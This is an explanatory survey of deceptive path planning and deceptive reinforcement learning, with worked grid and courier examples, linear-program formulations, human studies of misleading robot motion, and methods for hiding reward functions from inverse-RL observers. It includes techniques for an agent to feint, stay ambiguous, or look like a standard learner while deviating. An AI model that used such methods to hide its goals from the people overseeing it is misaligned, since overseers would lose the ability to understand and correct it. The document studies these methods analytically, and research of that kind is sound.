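The program often ran out of time, so better solutions may exist. The designer had the least room for improvement in block stacking, perhaps because plans there share few steps to begin with.

Cameras can prevent some hiding that barriers still allow. If the airport has no sensors around the entrance, an efficient passenger can take one step unseen even with the barrier in place. Adding a single camera beside the entrance brings the value back to 0.

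Dey and colleagues prove that finding the best road network within a limit on its total length is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Even deciding whether a given length of road can connect all the targets is NP-hard. Their program therefore improves a network step by step. It detaches the branch of the target that gives the least warning, reconnects it by a short road that gives more warning, and repeats. It usually finishes within seconds.

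On a tree of one-way roads, a deception budget doesn't help the intruder, because it can't come back from a wrong turn. If the roads are two-way, a budget of B lets the intruder drive B/2 down the wrong branch and return. But an observer who sees it turn around can react while it drives the B/2 back and then the whole length of the correct branch.

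## Finding the most deceptive route within a time or cost limit

Worst-case distinctiveness gives the longest time that a goal can stay hidden within a given cost limit, but an agent also needs a route. A planner can set a hard limit on cost and take the most deceptive route within it. Alternatively, it can add a penalty for exposure to the travel cost and take the route with the lowest total. The two methods often choose the same route, but the second can never select some good routes, however large or small the penalty.

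### A limit or a price

Suppose a courier can take any of three routes to the same address. Exposure here means the number of minutes during which the observer thinks the real destination is the likeliest. The weighted total is

total = travel time + w × exposure

where w is the number of extra minutes the courier would drive to avoid one minute of exposure.

| Route | Travel time | Exposure | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.8 | Total, w = 1 |
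|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 10 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Ring road | 24 | 7 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 31 |
| Past the decoy | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

With a limit of 25 minutes, the courier takes the ring road, the better hidden of the two routes that fit. No value of w leads to that choice. The ring road takes 4 minutes longer than the main road and has 3 minutes less exposure, so it beats the main road only if w is above 4/3. It is 4 minutes quicker than the route past the decoy but has 7 minutes more exposure, so it beats that route only if w is below 4/7. As w rises past 0.8, the planner switches directly from the 20-minute route to the 28-minute one.

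The same problem occurs on the grid with a block in the middle. There, 2, 4 or 6 extra moves hide the deceiver's goal for 1, 2 or 3 steps respectively, but 8 extra moves hide it for 14. Optimizing a weighted sum of moves and hidden steps selects either no detour or the 8-move detour, so it can't find the best detour for a convoy limited to 6 extra moves.

If the limit applies only on average, the weighted sum misses nothing useful. A courier who tosses a coin to choose between the main road and the route past the decoy drives for 24 minutes on average, the same as on the ring road, with an average exposure of 5 minutes instead of 7. But half of those trips take 28 minutes, so the coin toss is unsuitable when every trip must meet a shorter limit.

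A penalty for exposure is easier to compute with than a hard time limit. If exposure depends only on where the agent is, the planner can add the penalty to each stretch of road and run an ordinary shortest-path search. Under a hard limit, the planner must also track the time already spent, because a slower but better-hidden way of reaching a junction is worth keeping only if enough time remains.

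### An observer who expects some randomness

Savas and colleagues use a price in the main version of their method and a limit in their Manhattan example. Both depend on a model of what the observer expects. For each possible goal G, the observer imagines an agent that reaches G with the highest possible probability and, within that requirement, minimises the expected sum of

cost of the move − α × entropy of the choice

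Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is 0 if the agent always makes the same move in a given place, and ln 4 (about 1.39) if it is equally likely to make any of four moves. The efficiency parameter α sets how much randomness the observer expects, so a high α corresponds to a low λ.

The imagined agent makes move a in state s with probability

exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α)

where Q(s,a) is minus the cost of the move plus the expected value V of the next state, and

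V(s) = α × ln(sum over all moves a of exp(Q(s,a) / α))

Each goal has its own Q and V. V is a "soft" maximum of the values of the available moves, and for α close to 0 it equals minus the optimal cost of reaching the goal. Suppose the agent has two moves, one that leads to the goal at a total cost of 8 and another at a total cost of 10. The observer expects the lower-cost move 88% of the time with α = 1, but only 55% of the time with α = 10.

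To get the probability of a whole route, the observer multiplies the probabilities of its moves. Bayes' rule then gives the belief in each goal, and the cost travelled so far cancels as it does for the naive observer:

probability of G at s ∝ prior probability of G × exp((V(s) − V(start)) / α)

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the division by α, but multiplying the move probabilities gives a formula that includes it. For small α, the formula with the division is the naive observer's formula with λ = 1/α.

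### A penalty for every square

The planner uses these beliefs to compute a penalty f for each place that isn't a goal. As before, when the agent exaggerates, f is 1 minus the most likely decoy's lead in probability over the real goal. When the agent stays ambiguous, f is the sum of the differences between the goals' probabilities.

The 1 in the exaggeration formula keeps the penalty from falling below zero, but it also adds 1 to the total penalty for every move. The sum of f along a route is therefore the number of moves minus the decoy's total lead over the real goal, a weighted sum of travel and deception with a weight of 1. The table shows these totals on the open grid, with the real goal at (10,4) and the decoy at (10,−4), using the naive observer's beliefs.

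| Route | Moves | Total penalty, λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up first, then along row 4 | 14 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 18.4 |
| Along row 0 | 14 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| Along row −1 | 16 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 15.5 |
| Along row −2 | 18 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| Along row −4, almost to the decoy | 22 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 17.3 |

(In the model, an agent that enters any possible goal stays there, so the last route turns away one square before the decoy.)

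When λ is 10, one step down convinces the observer, and further steps down gain almost nothing. When λ is 1, the 22-move route has the lowest total of the five, though its last four moves reduce the penalty by only 0.3. Once the observer is nearly certain of the decoy, each move adds almost nothing to the total, so minimizing the total does little to keep the route short.

### Solving for the policy

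The observer's belief depends only on the agent's position, so the planner can work out a fixed penalty for every square in advance. Savas and colleagues can therefore find the best policy with a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number. Standard software solves such problems exactly. If the observer remembered the route, the planner would need a separate penalty for every possible history.

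The unknowns are x(s,a), the expected number of times that the agent makes move a in state s. The program minimises

sum of f(s) × x(s,a)

under two kinds of constraint. For every state, the expected number of departures minus the expected number of arrivals must be 1 at the start and 0 everywhere else, so that the agent never appears from nowhere. The expected number of arrivals at the real goal must also equal the highest probability with which any policy could reach it. The solution gives a policy directly, since the agent should choose each move in proportion to its x. If x is 0.6 for going right at some junction and 0.2 for going up, the agent goes right three times out of four.

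Savas and colleagues solve another linear program to pick the quickest of several equally deceptive policies. It minimises the expected number of moves, which is the sum of all the x(s,a), while keeping the total penalty at the minimum already found.

The extra program only breaks ties, so it never trades 0.3 of a penalty for four fewer moves. Enforcing a budget B would require adding a constraint to the original program that the sum of all the x(s,a) is at most the optimal cost plus B. This would limit only the average number of moves, so the solution could mix long and short trips, as the courier does by flipping a coin.

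Savas and colleagues encourage longer detours by discounting the penalty in each state. They multiply it by γ (gamma) raised to the smallest number of moves needed to reach that state from the start. With γ = 0.8, a square ten moves away counts for about a tenth of its normal penalty, so lingering in distant places adds little to the total. On the open grid with λ = 0.1, row 0 has the lowest undiscounted total of the five routes. With γ = 0.8, its total falls to 4.8, but the total for the route along row −4 falls to 4.3. In one of their own examples, the agent's path only bends towards the decoy without a discount, but goes all the way to it with γ = 0.8.

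The discount depends on distance from the start, and the user learns how long the trip is only after solving the problem, so the user can't set the discount from a timetable.

### Why an observer who expects wandering can't be misled

In the first experiment, each move costs 10 and the agent exaggerates. For α up to 1, it reaches its goal by a route that avoids the squares an efficient agent would cross. As α rises to 5 and 6, the observer infers less from each odd move, and the agent takes a longer detour that goes closer to the decoy. At α = 20 and above, it takes a shortest path.

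An agent gains nothing from odd behaviour that the observer already expects. If the observer thinks all goals are equally likely everywhere, the exaggeration penalty is exactly 1 in every square, so the route with the fewest moves has the lowest total. The ambiguity penalty is 0 in every square, so every route is equally good and the second program picks the quickest.

Beliefs become nearly uniform at a lower α under this model than under the naive observer's simpler formula, because V counts every roundabout route as well as the optimal one. On an open grid, the number of routes with L moves grows roughly as 4 to the power L, and the weight of each falls as exp(−10L/α). Once α exceeds 10/ln 4, or about 7, the roundabout routes together outweigh the direct ones, and the agent's position is little help in guessing its goal. Walls raise this threshold somewhat by reducing the number of routes.

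### Thirty or forty minutes in Manhattan

For Manhattan, Savas and colleagues treated driving speed on each street as random, following a distribution fitted to real data. To account for the 40-minute time limit, they made a separate copy of every junction for each half-minute of elapsed time, or 80 copies of each. The driver's state then includes both place and time, which lets the linear program enforce the required 80% chance of arriving in time.

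With a limit of 30 minutes, the driver takes a shortest route, with no deception. With 40 minutes, the driver crosses to the left side of the road network, feints towards the decoy and then turns to the real goal.

The example includes only these two limits, so it does not show whether the change between them is gradual or sudden. Savas and colleagues also do not give the average driving times, which would show how much of the extra ten minutes the feint used. They chose 80% to make the effect easy to see. A driver who needed to be 95% sure of arriving on time would have less time for a detour under the same limit, because they would have to allow more for slow traffic.

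### Testing deceptive motion on people

A planner's deception works only if its model of the observer is right. The most extensive tests on people are in *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), which expands on their 2014 conference paper, *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*.

In an initial study, six volunteers drew deceptive paths for a dot that had to reach one of several goals. In 67% of cases, they exaggerated towards a decoy. Another 14% of the paths switched between pointing at the real goal and at the decoy, 7% went straight to the decoy and then to the real goal, and 5% stayed ambiguous. The volunteers had not been asked to save distance, and most of those who exaggerated took the dot over the top of the decoy, though passing underneath would have been shorter.

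To plan the robot's own paths, Dragan and colleagues minimise the observer's belief in the real goal, summed over the whole movement. They start with the direct path and improve it by small changes (gradient descent), which can leave the planner stuck at a path that no small change would improve. The formula neither limits nor penalises the robot's effort. Effort affects the result only through the observer's belief, because the observer expects the robot to minimise its squared speed summed over time.

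They say in one sentence of their discussion that with two goals, the easier it is to show the real goal, the more extra energy it takes to hide it. They don't measure this energy, but the claim fits the map with goals on opposite sides of the start, where a single step reveals the goal and a trip through the decoy is three times as long as the direct one.

In their main test, Dragan and colleagues compared the planner's path with a volunteer's, a professional animator's and the direct path. Each of 234 people watched part of a video of the moving dot and guessed its goal. All three deceptive paths misled people significantly more than the direct one. The planner did about as well as the animator, but close to the end of the planner's path, 65% of viewers recognised the real goal. The volunteer's path, which hovered around the decoy, fooled people for longer.

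The four videos lasted equally long, so the dot had to move faster on longer paths. If the dot moves at a steady speed on each path, a path 20% longer costs 20% more when cost is measured by distance, but 44% more when it is measured by squared speed added up over time.

In another test with 313 people, exaggeration deceived viewers more than ambiguity did, and ambiguity more than switching. People guessed the goal of the ambiguous dot correctly about half the time, as the model predicts. Its route should have left them undecided, but many were sure that it was "clearly" heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle. The planner also worked for a robot arm with seven joints, in a test with 120 people. Some viewers explained away the arm's turn towards the real goal as an adjustment.

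Deception took effort and also reduced people's trust in the robot. Twelve people played a game in which they had to grab the bottle that the robot was reaching for. After it deceived them once, they rated it a better opponent but trusted it less. Only seven of the twelve thought it had meant to deceive them.

Exaggeration also lost its advantage with repetition. Another 51 people watched six movements in a row and saw the real goal after each. Exaggeration fooled everyone the first time, while ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the sixth movement, ambiguity worked significantly better. The robot that did best overall exaggerated at first and then chose with equal probability between pointing at the decoy and pointing at the real goal.

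### Comparing three methods on the same maps

Savas and colleagues ran two online studies to compare their planner with Dragan and colleagues' gradient method and with going via the decoy. They tested only exaggeration. Each participant saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one route, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Twenty people saw each combination of method and percentage.

The 320 people in the first study saw a 9-by-9 grid with walls and two goals far apart. The linear program and the trip through the decoy both misled people significantly more than the gradient method and the shortest path did, but the linear program wasn't clearly more deceptive than the trip through the decoy. The linear program's route led to wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the gradient method's route. The gradient method's route revealed the goal after its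 first quarter, probably because small changes to a path can't move it to the other side of a wall.

In the second study, which had 240 participants and four possible goals, the linear program was significantly more deceptive than going via the decoy. It was no better than the gradient method at making people's first guess wrong, but people who saw its route were more likely to leave the real goal out of their second guess as well.

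That victory over the decoy strategy is less impressive than it looks. Savas and colleagues sent the agent through the decoy nearest to the real goal, which on this map lies on a shortest path to that goal, so the agent simply followed an ordinary shortest path. Masters and Sardina choose the decoy with the smallest β, the distance from the real goal at which the two goals tie. For a decoy on the way to the real goal, β is the whole distance between them, the largest value possible for a decoy that far away, so their rule might well have picked a different one.

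Savas and colleagues didn't report the lengths of the routes or say that they kept them equal. In the first study the lengths almost certainly differed, since one route was the shortest path and another went via a distant decoy. Showing people the same percentage of each route doesn't correct for this, because the agent is still further from its goal on the longer route, which makes that route look more deceptive. On the open grid, three quarters of the way along the 14-move route, the agent has 3.5 moves left. At the same stage of the 22-move route through the decoy, it has 5.5 left and is still on the decoy's side of row 0.

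The studies show that these routes can mislead people and that, when there are walls, searching the whole map works better than adjusting a direct path. They don't show which method deceives best for a given extra distance. The test statistics printed for the first study are also misreported, since they fit three methods and 240 participants, which is the design of the second study.

### Planners with an adjustable price

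Nichols (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, measured path length and deception together at several prices. The vehicle in these simulations moves at constant speed and can't turn sharply. Each metre of its path costs

1 − w × D

where w is between 0 and 1 and D is, in one version, the decoy's lead over the real goal in the observer's beliefs. With w = 1, this is Savas and colleagues' exaggeration penalty. In the other version, D measures how undecided the observer is among all the goals.

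The observer was a neural network trained on 40,000 nearly optimal paths to predict destinations. The planner used a similar network, trained on different paths, to estimate the observer's predictions. Nichols generated 500 paths on each of three maps for every setting and averaged the observer's accuracy along the whole path.

With five possible goals, the observer guessed correctly 46% of the time on nearly optimal paths. Paths that favoured a decoy reduced this to 10% and were at most 16% longer than optimal. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so these paths misled the observer. Paths built at random reduced its accuracy to about 17% but were 40% longer than optimal.

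In a larger simulation of a delivery drone, the observer's accuracy fell from 47% to 19% with paths 29% longer. When the planner instead tried to keep the observer undecided, accuracy fell to 27% with paths 22% longer. The same kind of planner can therefore add nearly twice as much distance on another map with another vehicle.

The observer was trained only on honest paths, so it is easy to deceive. Averaging accuracy over the whole path also favours longer paths, as in the studies with people. Unlike the linear program, Nichols's search is not guaranteed to find the path with the lowest total, because the network's output also depends on earlier positions.

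### Planners with an adjustable time limit

A driver is more likely to know the time of an appointment than the right value of w. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) trained a planner that takes a step limit as its setting. The planner learns by trial and error from rewards, and at each step it receives its distance to each goal, the number of steps left and a map of its immediate surroundings.

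The agent earns a deception bonus the first time it enters each place, so it can't collect more by revisiting places. It gains 1 for reaching the real goal. If it exceeds the limit, it loses 1 and all the bonuses it has earned. Fatemi and colleagues trained it on six small grids, with random limits ranging from the length of the shortest path to the length of the trip through the decoy, so it learned what to do with both very little and plenty of spare time.

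They then tested it on new maps of up to 100 by 100 squares without further training. With a limit of 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, the exaggerating agent passed the decoy before going to its real goal on every test map. On another grid, it took a shortest path when it had no spare steps, and went further out of its way as the number of spare steps rose to 30, 60 and 90. The user can change the limit during the trip.

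Fatemi and colleagues give no table of path costs, but they found that in a simulated forest, the distance travelled closely followed the length allowed. The limit is therefore a reasonable estimate of the path cost, and a limit of 1.5 times the shortest path may mean up to 50% extra distance. The rewards encourage longer paths because they don't directly penalize moves, and the agent can earn a bonus for each new place it visits. For ambiguity, the benefit of extra length in the forest seemed to level off, and the agent added "wrinkles" to its path so that it reached the goal exactly on time. If a user allows more time than the deception needs, the agent may still take a longer path to use it up.

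The limit is also softer than the one in the Manhattan example. Being late reduces the agent's reward during training, but nothing prevents the trained agent from being late, whereas the linear program either meets its required chance of arrival or has no solution.

*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, from May 2026, describes a planner that needs no training. The agent lists every possible sequence of its next few moves and scores each one by a weighted sum of progress towards the real goal and towards the decoy. It then picks a sequence at random, with lower scores more likely to be chosen, and repeats the process after moving. Looking three moves ahead on a grid means comparing at most 64 sequences, however large the map is. The weights can change along the route, so the agent can head mainly for the decoy for a set number of steps and then switch to its real goal.

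The time budget is an optional weighted term in the sum, and the basic tests of exaggeration and ambiguity don't use it. With little randomness, the planner closely followed the linear program's route on one of Savas and colleagues' maps, which suggests that looking a few moves ahead can be enough on a simple map. But the results include only maps of where the agents went and a score for the direction they faced, so they don't show how much the deception lengthened the routes.

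Both newer planners treat a position as ambiguous if it is equally far from the real goal and the decoy. This works if the start is also equally far from both, but otherwise such a position can reveal the real goal. Suppose two goals are 8 and 11 units from the start and 9 units apart, and the agent stands halfway between them, 4.5 units from each. It is now 3.5 units closer to the near goal than it was at the start and 6.5 units closer to the far one, so the naive observer favours the far goal. If that is the real goal, the agent's position has revealed it.

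The 2026 planner imposes a hard limit when two agents share a supply of energy. The pair may use up to 450 of their 1,500 total steps for deception, and the planner discards any joint move that would exceed this allowance. When one agent used four times as much energy per step as the other, the agent that used less made the larger detours. The most deceptive plan for a team within a limit may therefore leave most of the misleading to whichever member can do it with the least energy.

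## Deception paid for in lost reward

Poachers who watch forest rangers' daily patrols of a reserve for long enough can work out which areas the rangers value most, and so where the animals are. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses this example to introduce a broader kind of secret than a single destination. The agent collects rewards over time, and the observer tries to infer its reward function, the rule that sets the reward for each action in each state. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from rewards to behaviour.

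The cost of misleading such an observer is

loss = best achievable expected reward − expected reward of the deceptive policy

A hidden destination is a special case, in which arriving earns a large reward and each move costs a little.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose a planner chooses the policy with the highest value of

expected reward + τ × D

where D is a deception score between 0 and M, and τ (tau) sets how much the agent cares about deception. The planner could have chosen the best honest policy instead, so the deceptive policy's total must be at least as high:

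reward(deceptive) + τ × D(deceptive) ≥ reward(honest) + τ × D(honest)

Rearranging gives

loss ≤ τ × [D(deceptive) − D(honest)] ≤ τM

The agent therefore never gives up more than τ units of reward for each unit of deception it gains. If D is the share of the time that the observer is wrong and τ is 2, the agent loses at most 2 points, whatever the task. However, if every deception would reduce its reward by at least 3 points, the agent stays honest.

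In tasks that go on indefinitely, planners usually discount future rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, with γ a little below 1. The factors γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ). In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) prove a version of the limit for planners that add a term at every step. If that term, including its weight, always lies between L and U, the loss is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ). For example, an agent that values random choices among four moves might add 0.1 times their entropy, which is at most 0.14 per step. With γ = 0.99, it loses at most 14 points, which is 14% of the total if it could have earned 1 point per step, or 100 in all.

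### Three ways to mislead about a reward

Kim and colleagues apply the same argument to three kinds of deception. Like Savas and colleagues, they describe a policy by x(s,a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, but they discount later visits. The expected reward is then the sum of x(s,a) times the reward for each action. Let x* be the visits under the best honest policy. The planner maximises one of the following:

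diversionary: reward + β × sum of (x − x*)²

targeted: reward − β × sum of (x − x_target)²

equivocal: reward − β × (visits to real goals − visits to decoys)²

In diversionary deception, the agent departs from its honest behavior in any direction, so that the observer reaches some wrong conclusion. In targeted deception, it behaves more like a false pattern that the user has chosen, and in equivocal deception, it balances its visits between real and decoy goals. In all three, the agent must still visit its real goals a minimum number of times.

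The weight β plays the part of τ. Write R* for the best achievable reward, H for 1/(1 − γ) and N for the number of state-action pairs. Kim and colleagues prove these limits on the share of R* that the agent loses:

diversionary: (β/R*) × [sum of x*² + H²]

targeted: (β/R*) × [sum of (x*² − 2 × x_target × x*) − H²/N + 2H × largest x_target]

equivocal: (β/R*) × (honest visits to real goals − honest visits to decoys)²

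The equivocal limit is zero if the honest policy already visits both kinds of goal equally often. This corresponds to the open grid, where a shortest route keeps the two goals tied. The diversionary limit is much looser because it allows for a policy that has nothing in common with the honest one.

### Hiding the important computer

Kim and colleagues tested the three methods on a simulated network of five agents, some real and some decoys. Each agent is in one of four conditions, from normal to breached, and can wait, defend itself or reset. The opponent watches 500 runs of 500 steps each, infers the agents' rewards and attacks the agent that seems most important. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of inferring the rewards and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows the attacks by an opponent that used a neural network to infer them. Without deception, it picked a real agent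 at least 99 times out of 100.

| Deception | Agents | β | Optimal reward kept | Attacks on a real agent, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 1 real, 4 decoys | 0.4 | 98.04% | 0 |
| Diversionary | 2 real, 3 decoys | 0.4 | 99.07% | 0 |
| Targeted | 1 real, 1 chosen decoy, 3 others | 0.02 | 99.95% | 0 |
| Targeted | 1 real, 2 chosen decoys, 2 others | 0.02 | 99.90% | 0 |
| Equivocal | 1 real, 1 chosen decoy, 3 others | 50 | 99.99% | 36 |
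| Equivocal | 1 real, 2 chosen decoys, 2 others | 50 | 99.98% | 34 |

Targeted deception worked best. It sent every attack to a chosen decoy while losing no more than 0.1% of the reward. It also worked at every higher β tested.

Diversionary deception was less predictable. With one real agent, a β of 0.3 had no effect on the attacks and 0.4 diverted all of them, but at 0.9 the opponent found the real agent 42 times, about twice as often as it would have by guessing. The formula rewards any change in behaviour, whether or not it misleads anyone, which may be why raising β didn't always help.

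The proved limits on lost reward were far above the measured losses. With two real agents, a β of 0.243 guarantees that diversionary deception keeps at least 80% of the reward. The limit grows in proportion to β, so at 0.4 it allows a loss of 33%, while the measured loss was 0.93%. In the scenarios with two chosen decoys, the limit was about 2.4% for targeted deception, which lost 0.10%, and about 4.2% for equivocal deception, which lost 0.02%.

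The way the task scores decoys helps to explain the small losses. A decoy's rewards and costs are 1% of a real agent's, so a real agent loses 5 points for an unnecessary defence, but a decoy loses only 0.05. The team can therefore use its decoys to mislead the opponent while losing very little reward.

Each real agent also earns a baseline of 10 points per step, from which its costs are subtracted. Suppose an honest agent averages 9.5 points after costs of 0.5, and deception adds 0.1 to those costs. The agent loses about 1% of its reward, but its costs rise by 20%. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best or how many points are lost to deception, but a large enough constant can make the percentage of reward lost as small as one likes.

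### Losing reward without hiding anything

An agent can also give up a lot of reward and still reveal its goal. One older method makes the agent's choices as random as possible while keeping its expected reward above a minimum. Chirra and colleagues prove that this fails against a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. An observer using that technique who knows how often the agent takes each action in each state recovers a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. This holds for any minimum above the expected reward of purely random behaviour.

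Even the most random policy favours better actions. An agent might take the better of two moves 88% of the time or, if it gives up more reward, 55% of the time. Either way, an observer who sees enough choices learns which move it prefers. In experiments, ten recorded runs were enough for the observer to find a policy almost as good as the agent's best one, even when the agent had given up much of its reward.

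Chirra and colleagues' alternative also sets a minimum reward, but within that limit the agent maximises an "anti-reward", which is high for actions that the best policy rarely takes. This makes some poor places look valuable. The correlation between the true rewards and those the observer recovered, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, averaged 0.03 and 0.05 on two small grid worlds and 0.30 on randomly generated problems. With a rival method that adds noise during learning, it averaged 0.09, 0.11 and 0.31, so the improvement in secrecy was small. Another version of the anti-reward did worse than the noise on all three. Direct control over the minimum reward is a clearer advantage, since the reward left after adding noise varied widely.

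### Learning to be ambiguous

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* describes two agents that use Q-values to choose between ambiguous and efficient actions as they go. For each possible goal, Q(s,a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. An action's shortfall for a goal is how far its Q-value falls below that of the best available action. The agent assumes that the observer adds up the shortfalls for each goal and considers a goal less likely the larger its total. Without discounting or chance, that total is the detour, and the observer is the naive observer with λ = 1.

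The first agent, the ambiguity model, discards actions that don't bring it closer to its real goal. It also stops considering decoys that an action would move it away from. Among the remaining actions, it picks the one that would leave the observer most uncertain.

On the open grid without diagonal moves, this agent would walk along row 0 and take no extra steps, because every move towards the goal is efficient. With diagonal moves, an action can bring the agent closer to the goal without being the most efficient one. Stepping right from (6,0) adds 1 to the distance travelled but shortens the remaining trip by only 0.41. The agent would take that step to keep the goals tied, and its whole trip would be 20% longer than necessary.

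The other agent, the irrationality model, maximises a weighted sum of two terms, one for efficiency and one for behaviour that makes no sense for any of the goals. When the two terms had equal weight, some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

The tests used 40 path-planning layouts and 10 Pac-Man maps. The deception score was the probability of the most likely decoy minus that of the real goal, averaged along the path. Honest agents scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16 and the most irrational agent −0.009. The ambiguity model therefore cut the real goal's average lead by only a third, and even the most irrational agent did not quite eliminate it.

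In another test, 69 people were warned that the agent might be hiding its destination, then watched parts of its paths. They guessed the destination less accurately than the program did, even when the agent was honest. With three possible goals and three quarters of the path visible, they identified the ambiguous agent's goal slightly more often than the honest agent's. Ambiguity hid the goal better when there were five possible goals.

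### When the agent has to learn the map

The ambiguity model in those path-planning tests had exact Q-values, calculated from a known map. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that it does much worse if it has to learn those values by trial and error. It trains by heading honestly for each goal in turn, so it learns little about the places between the goals, where a deceptive route is likely to go. In those places, it may wander or never reach its goal. Their agent, DEAM, acts deceptively during training, so it explores the places it will later pass through. It also learns about every goal from each step.

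They compared the agents on the same 40 layouts.

| Agent | Mean path cost | Extra cost | Average belief in the real goal | Steps after the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60.6 | 0% | 74% | 29.0 |
| Ambiguity model, exact values | 69.7 | 15% | 65% | 21.8 |
| DEAM | 76.1 | 26% | 62% | 24.9 |
| Ambiguity model, learned values | 124 | 105% | 61% | 80.0 |

The extra costs here come from comparing mean path costs. Lewis and Miller also put the cost of DEAM's paths at 1.1 times the optimum, apparently because they compared each path with the honest one on the same map.

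With exact values, taking a path 15% longer cut the number of steps travelled after the goal was revealed by about 7. The agent that learned honestly had a similar average belief score, but it travelled 80 steps after revealing its goal. Poor learning can therefore lose more reward than deception does. Even with the better agents, the observer was on average fairly confident of the real goal.

In another test, a pirate raced to whichever goal seemed most likely and tried to capture the agent there. It caught the honest agent 64.5% of the time and DEAM 54.0%. It caught the ambiguity model 57.1% of the time when that model used exact values but 79.5% when it used learned ones, so a long enough detour was worse than no deception.

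### Why the percentages can't be compared

In these studies, deception seems to reduce reward by 15% or more on maps but by less than 2% in network defence. Much of that gap comes from differences in how the studies measure the loss.

The same detour takes away a smaller share of a larger reward. On the 40 layouts, the ambiguity model with exact values travelled 9.1 units further than the honest agent on average. Without discounting, its reward is 23% lower than the honest agent's if reaching the goal earns 100 points, as in Lewis and Miller's experiments, but only 0.09% lower if it earns 10,000, as in the 2021 experiments.

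Discounting can make a delay look even smaller. If the only reward comes on arrival, an agent that arrives k steps late loses a share of

1 − γ^k

The percentage of reward lost depends on γ and the number of extra moves, not on the length of the trip. On the open grid, going through the decoy takes 22 moves instead of 14. The agent loses 7.7% of its reward with γ = 0.99 but only 0.8% with γ = 0.999, though the trip is 57% longer in both cases. A 2% loss could mean a delay of 2 moves with γ = 0.99, 20 with 0.999 or 202 with 0.9999, so you can tell almost nothing about the delay from the percentage unless you also know γ.

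In tasks without an end, discounting can also hide losses that come late. With γ = 0.9, the steps after the fortieth together carry 1.5% of the total weight. If every step was worth the same, an agent could earn the full reward for 40 steps and nothing afterwards, and still get 98.5% of the optimal discounted reward.

An agent can also take many deceptive actions even when they make up a small percentage of the total. *Deceptive Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among several options while an observer checks whether it behaves like a standard learning program. Over T choices, the number of times such a program tries inferior options grows like log T. For the deceptive agent, that number can grow like √T and its behavior will still seem plausible. If that meant exactly √T choices, the agent would make 100 deceptive choices out of 10,000 (1%)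 and 1,000 out of a million (0.1%).

Sometimes the agent gives up something other than reward or distance. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes a radar that hides its power budget from a target by deliberately departing from that budget, and it has to depart further to hide the budget better. Comparing this with a longer journey would require knowing what the power is worth.

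Distance and reward are easiest to compare when an agent earns a fixed fee per trip and makes one trip after another. If every trip takes 15% longer, the agent's earnings per hour fall by 13%, which is the deception cost as Price and colleagues define it. The largest loss in the network experiment, 1.96%, corresponds to trips that take 2% longer. That is much less than the typical increase on maps, but the network task has a generous baseline and decoys that can misbehave with almost no loss of reward.

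## Opponents who learn, suspect deception or act on their guess

In most of the studies so far, the observer doesn't act on its guess, so deception can only make the trip longer. An opponent who acts on a guess can also lengthen an honest trip. The agent then has to compare the total cost of each plan, including the effect of the opponent's response, and a detour may have a lower total than the shortest route.

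In the earlier open-grid example, the real goal is at (10,4) and the decoy is at (10,−4). Suppose the opponent can block one goal, once, when the agent is five steps from its real goal. The opponent doesn't know how this moment is chosen, so it can't infer anything from the timing. It blocks whichever goal seems more likely. If it blocks the real goal, the agent has to take a detour that adds six steps, but blocking the decoy adds none.

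An agent that climbs to row 4 first is at (5,4) when the opponent acts, and its goal is obvious. The trip takes 14 + 6 = 20 moves. If the agent travels along row 0 instead, it is at (9,0) when the opponent acts, and the goals tie. The opponent guesses right half the time, so the trip takes 17 moves on average. If the agent travels along row −1, it has reached (10,−1), where the naive observer with λ = 1 assigns the decoy a probability of 88%. The opponent blocks the decoy, and the trip takes 16 moves.

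The feint adds two moves and saves six, for a net saving of four. Compared with a 14-move trip without interference, the feint takes 14% more moves, the ambiguous route 21% more and the honest route 43% more.

How much the agent gains by hiding its goal depends on how far the opponent can delay it. If a correct block adds D steps, the honest route takes 14 + D steps, the ambiguous route along row 0 takes 14 + D/2 on average, and the feint along row −1 takes 16. The feint is shorter than the honest route if D is more than 2, and shorter than the ambiguous route's average if D is more than 4.

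### An opponent who expects the feint

Suppose the opponent knows that this agent always veers away from its real goal. When the opponent sees the agent on row −1, it blocks (10,4), and the feinting route takes 16 + 6 = 22 moves.

| Route | Cost against a naive opponent | Cost against an opponent who knows the agent's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Up first, then along row 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Along row 0 | 17 | 17 |
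| Along row −1 | 16 | 22 |

The feint saves one move compared with row 0 if the opponent is naive and loses five if it isn't. It is the better choice only if the agent is more than five-sixths sure that the opponent is naive.

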